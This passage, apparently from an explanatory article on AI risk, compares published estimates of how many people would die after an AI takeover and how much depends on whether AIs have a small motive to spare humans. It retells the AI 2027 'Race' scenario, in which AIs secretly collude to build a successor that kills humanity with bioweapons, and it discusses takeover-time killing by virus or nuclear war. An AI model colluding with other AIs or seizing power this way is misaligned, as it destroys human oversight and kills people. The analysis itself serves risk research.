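0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68,

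or about 70 percent.

He then revises the risk down slightly for two reasons. First, he gives perhaps a 30 percent chance that AIs would be motivated to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on people. That motive would probably outweigh impatience or a race, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15. Second, AIs might not want to expand quickly. He concludes that industrial expansion has about a 25 percent chance of killing a large fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance of killing everyone.

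He then adds two other ways people could die.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 percent | 25 percent chance that a large fraction of people die |
| AIs that want people dead, or want to change them drastically | 4 percent | 8 percent chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5 percent | 25 percent of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that expansion doesn't cause extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is then

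0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of everyone alive.

### How much depends on the small motive

One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepts the structure of the argument but puts the chance of a small motive to spare people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader gives 1 percent to an AI caring because of its training, 1 percent to payment from people in other quantum branches, and 5 to 10 percent to aliens. The figure for training is low because making an AI care about people in a way that survives superintelligence would take a lot of successful alignment work, and if that work had succeeded, there probably wouldn't have been a takeover.

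With 10 percent in place of 85, Greenblatt's first step gives

0.10 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.08,

so the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from 68 percent to 8.

He doesn't say exactly how he gets from this step to his 15 percent chance of extinction through expansion. But he holds that AIs with all the power and no motive to spare people would kill everyone, and he also puts the chance that they have no such motive at 15 percent. If that is the link, we can redo the rest of the calculation with his other numbers unchanged. The totals below allow for overlap between the causes, so the first row has 22 percent rather than 25.

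| Chance of a small motive | Exists and is enough | Extinction from any cause | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 percent | 68 percent | 22 percent | 50 percent |
| 50 percent | 40 percent | 54 percent | 70 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 percent | 91 percent | 94 percent |

Doubling the other two chances of extinction, to 8 and 10 percent, would raise the 22 percent only to 30 percent. Most of the disagreement between Greenblatt and this reader therefore comes from one number, which neither of them can measure.

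Greenblatt's view of that number has shifted. In one comment, he gives a roughly 50 percent chance that an AI would be slightly kind. Elsewhere he gives about 35 percent that it would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gives 75 percent that trade would make it spend that much, provided that it cares about acausal trade and nobody offers it more for a different outcome. If kindness and trade were independent, those figures would give an 84 percent chance of at least one, close to his original 85. But he agrees that they are linked, because people's unwillingness to rescue other humans would be evidence against both. That link lowers the total, and so do the conditions on trade.

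He now thinks expansion has about a 35 percent chance of killing more than half of humanity. His earlier estimate was a 25 percent chance of it killing a large fraction. He also thinks something close to extinction is about 25 percent likely. If that estimate also covers expansion alone, his other numbers imply a total chance of extinction of about 32 percent.

Another commenter puts the chance that humans survive through trade at no more than 50 percent, and through kindness at no more than about 25 percent. The commenter would put trade below 1 percent if not for doubts about their own reasoning. A third mainly came away from the exchange doubting that anyone knows enough to estimate the odds.

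### Higher and lower estimates

In his 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano estimated that an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. Greenblatt's 50 percent measures something different, the average share of everyone alive who would die. A 50 percent chance of killing two billion people would mean one billion deaths on average, or about 12 percent of humanity. Later in the exchange, Christiano also defended 50 percent as a reasonable guess for an AI killing everyone, so he wasn't consistent about which outcome he meant.

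He didn't think indifference accounted for most of the danger. His 50 percent estimate also covers wars during the takeover, AIs that care a little but can't coordinate, and AIs with spiteful preferences about people. Someone could accept his estimate and still think it fairly unlikely that an AI would kill people just to use their resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone would die. They write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they don't mean this as hyperbole, and Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, puts Yudkowsky's estimate above 99 percent. Their prediction assumes that someone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, so it covers both whether the AI takes over and whether people then die. If people would die only after a takeover, the chance of extinction given a takeover must be at least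 as high. Greenblatt's other numbers would give 99 percent only if the chance of a small motive were about 1 percent. Soares was more guarded in 2023, when he called the reasons for an AI to keep people relatively implausible but said he wasn't arguing for high confidence.

Another writer who compared their results with Greenblatt's expects about 89 percent of people to die in a takeover. This writer worries more that an AI might run a physics experiment that overturns its understanding of the world, and then deliberately kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. The writer is less worried about an AI calculating how many galaxies it would lose by sparing people.

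The 2026 estimate closest to Greenblatt's comes from Buck Shlegeris, his colleague at Redwood Research. Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about how many people would then die. Together, these views imply about a 9 percent chance of extinction from such a takeover. In a 2026 survey of 59 people who work on existential risk, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. The survey question combined these two outcomes, which Greenblatt separates. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but still saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

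Most other well-known figures are not conditional on a takeover, so they are easy to misread here. Shariatmadari mentions a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for "extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction" was 5 percent. That figure is low largely because it includes futures in which nothing goes badly wrong. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* cites Christiano's guesses of 22 percent for an AI takeover and 20 percent for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. The 20 percent includes deaths from causes other than a takeover, so dividing it by the 22 percent would overstate the chance that a takeover kills most people.

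The same article gives results from a forecasting tournament on existential risk. The median expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, killing at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 2 percent and 0.4 percent. The extinction figures are a quarter and a fifth of the catastrophe figures, which is close to Greenblatt's 25 percent, but a catastrophe on that scale could happen without a takeover, and a ratio of two medians need not match any one person's view.

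According to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, the forecasters' most common argument against extinction was that killing almost everyone is incredibly difficult. Many people live in remote, harsh places that a nuclear or biological attack might miss, and an AI might not bother to hunt them down. The article replies that the survivors would still have to live with the side effects of the AI's growing industry. The forecasters' argument is good when applied to a single attack but much weaker when applied to an industry that keeps doubling, because living somewhere remote would not protect people from a hotter planet.

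Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, also estimates AI control separately from human extinction. He collected sets of events that an AI takeover or AI-caused extinction might belong to, and used them to get a starting estimate before considering more specific arguments. The expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the odds of extinction. He describes the exercise as rough and subjective, and the result depends on which events he thought were similar.

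### The "Race" ending of AI 2027

AI 2027, a detailed scenario by a group of forecasters, has two endings. In "Slowdown", people catch the AI's misalignment in time, and a small committee ends up in control of a superintelligence. In "Race", American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits their goals. Those goals include almost no concern for what people want, much as most people barely consider what insects want.

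By early 2030, robot factories have filled their special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then decides people are too much of an obstacle and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival.

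By 2035, the AI has launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space and turned it into rings of satellites around the Sun. Laboratories, data centres and particle colliders cover the Earth. Wild animals and plants exist only as stored genomes and scans. The AI has engineered human-like creatures, which sit in offices all day and approve of everything it does.

Earth is still in one piece, because a few trillion tons is less than a billionth of its mass. Even if the satellites were made of the thin iron film that Armstrong and Sandberg describe and orbited at Mercury's distance, they would block only about a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's light. Nobody needs the planet's core or people's atoms, but people die because they are in the way of construction on the surface.

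The scenario shows how these events could fit together, but it isn't evidence of how likely they are. It assumes that the AI has almost no concern for people and that no one offers to pay it to spare them. Those assumptions set in advance the number that Greenblatt and his critics disagree about most.

### Deaths that have nothing to do with resources

An AI might kill people to win or keep power, even if it had no use for Earth. Greenblatt thinks this would be less deadly than many expect, partly because human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population. Commenters reply that coup leaders need people to govern and risk sanctions for mass murder, and that an AI may have neither concern.

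One view is that killing during the takeover is by far the most plausible route to extinction, because an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to fear missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Once it had enough robots to keep its industry running, killing people with a virus would remove most of that uncertainty. Greenblatt answers that an attack could provoke a much stronger response, while an AI that people trust can keep gaining power quietly. He also points out that in AI 2027 the killing comes so late that it barely affects whether the AI wins.

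Another commenter suggests that an AI could start a nuclear war, since robots would survive it better than people. Greenblatt thinks a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the commenter accepts that their figure was probably out of date. But Greenblatt also expects failed takeover attempts to kill people. More rogue AIs would also make it more likely that at least one would benefit from a pandemic.

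If the takeover had a 50 percent chance of causing extinction, instead of Greenblatt's 5 percent, the total chance of extinction would be about 59 percent, even with the small motive still at 85 percent. Someone could therefore give a high estimate of extinction without believing that the AI would want Earth's resources.

### Surviving people and a surviving planet

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the chance that Earth stays intact after a takeover. Estimates of human survival can't substitute for one, because an AI with only a small motive to keep people alive might house them in shelters on a ruined planet. Those people would all count as survivors in Greenblatt's figures. A virus could also kill everyone but leave the forests standing.

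Whether people survive depends on what counts as death. One commenter expects that most people who fully understood the choice would prefer a comfortable life as an upload to a bare one in a shelter. Another thinks many people, especially religious ones, would rather die than become an upload that an AI might sell to aliens. Greenblatt says his numbers change little whether or not uploading people without their consent counts as killing them.

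The small motive he describes also concerns only humans. A commenter points out that an AI might care about people no more than it cares about whales or chimpanzees. It would then have to protect many more creatures and their ecosystems, which would take far more resources. That AI would have a better reason to spare the whole Earth, but if its motive were only strong enough to shelter people, it might not save anyone.
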